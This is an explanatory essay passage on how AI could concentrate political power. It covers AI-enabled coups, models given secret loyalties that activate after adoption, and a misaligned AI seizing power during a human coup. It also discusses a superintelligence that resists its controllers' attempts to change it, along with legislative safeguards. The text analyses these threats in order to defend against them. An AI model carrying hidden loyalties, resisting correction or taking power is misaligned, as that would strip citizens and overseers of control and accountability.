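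A government could reduce the danger by requiring named officials to make important decisions and explain them without AI's help. It could also regularly test whether departments can still do essential work with their AI systems off. These rules would take time and money, so legislators would have to apply them to every department at once, or the departments that complied would look inefficient.

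### Seizing power with AI

Somebody might also take power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a small group or even one person seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. These people can refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom is 90% likely to obey, and fails if any one refuses. If they decide independently, there is a 12% chance that all 20 will obey. If AI replaces 15 of the commanders and always obeys, the chance rises to 59%.

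AI could help plotters in three ways. A leader could openly replace people with systems that obey only the leader. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that appears only after the army or government has adopted it. Or a few officials could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

One objection is that plotters would have to trust AI to take power and then hand it over to them. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt would also make it easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. That risk should deter careful plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead anyway, exposing everyone else to both a human coup and an AI takeover.

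Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most advanced systems. Governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that no single developer could disable or control all of it. Relying on more developers is in tension with slowing the race, because labs in Gan's earlier model race harder when there are more of them. However, several groups could share supervised access to the same model without each building one.

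### Should legislators have to approve government AI?

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a safeguard modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Congress would list the government activities in which AI could most threaten liberty, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. Using AI for these activities would be illegal unless Congress had approved the particular system.

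To get approval, the president would have to describe the system, its safeguards, who could use it and for what. Congress could then demand changes before passing a law allowing its use. The government would not need approval to develop and test systems, or to use simpler AI that was unlikely to replace many officials. Employees who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

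The proposal tries to replace a check that automation would remove. Human officials may refuse an illegal order because they fear prison, care about their reputation or think the order is wrong. An AI system built only to obey would have none of these reasons to refuse. LawAI gives the example of a system that searches security footage, purchased data and mortgage applications for possible crimes. It could catch thousands of criminals, but a president could also have it investigate only political opponents.

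Congress may be too divided to do this job well. LawAI acknowledges the problem and suggests a new research office to advise members, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. It also notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. Gridlock would be safer than it is now, because the ban would stay in place, but it could also keep useful systems out of government for years.

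A president whose party controls Congress might get approval easily, and one who planned a coup would ignore the law. The rule could still help because soldiers, officials and suppliers would know in advance that a secret deployment was illegal, and would find it easier to refuse. It would work best if Congress passed it while the government still needed those people.

### Could democracy survive superintelligence?

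The most pessimistic view is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. The controllers could ignore any law Congress passed against its use, and if the president sent the army to seize the data centre, the AI could defeat the army. People would keep their rights only as long as the controllers chose to respect them.

This argument assumes that one group gets far ahead of everyone else. If several groups had similar AI, they could resist any one of them. A country could try to preserve that balance by sharing each new generation of AI before it became strong enough to defeat all copies of the previous one. But wide access also helps terrorists and other criminals, and the plan works only if progress is slow. As the summary of Ord's views explains, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind when progress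 is steady. If AI suddenly speeds up its own development, the first lab to reach that point could gain a lead equivalent to many years of progress.

Another possible safeguard is to build AI that refuses orders to violate people's rights, whoever gives them. To protect democracy from the people who control the AI, it would also have to resist their attempts to change it. Developers might then be unable to correct a mistake in its values.

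Even a benevolent superintelligence might not be accountable. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that citizens can hold a government to account only if they can understand its decisions well enough to challenge them. Rost applies six tests of good government to a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might keep the authority within its mandate and help society cope if it broke down, but they couldn't ensure that citizens understood its reasons or free citizens from depending on its goodwill.

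Voters already delegate decisions they don't fully understand to institutions such as central banks. But legislators can hire other economists to check a central bank's work, and they can take away its powers. Checking a superintelligence would probably require other AI that people had good reason to trust, and taking away its powers would require a way to switch it off that it couldn't block. Legislators would need to insist on both before giving it any authority.
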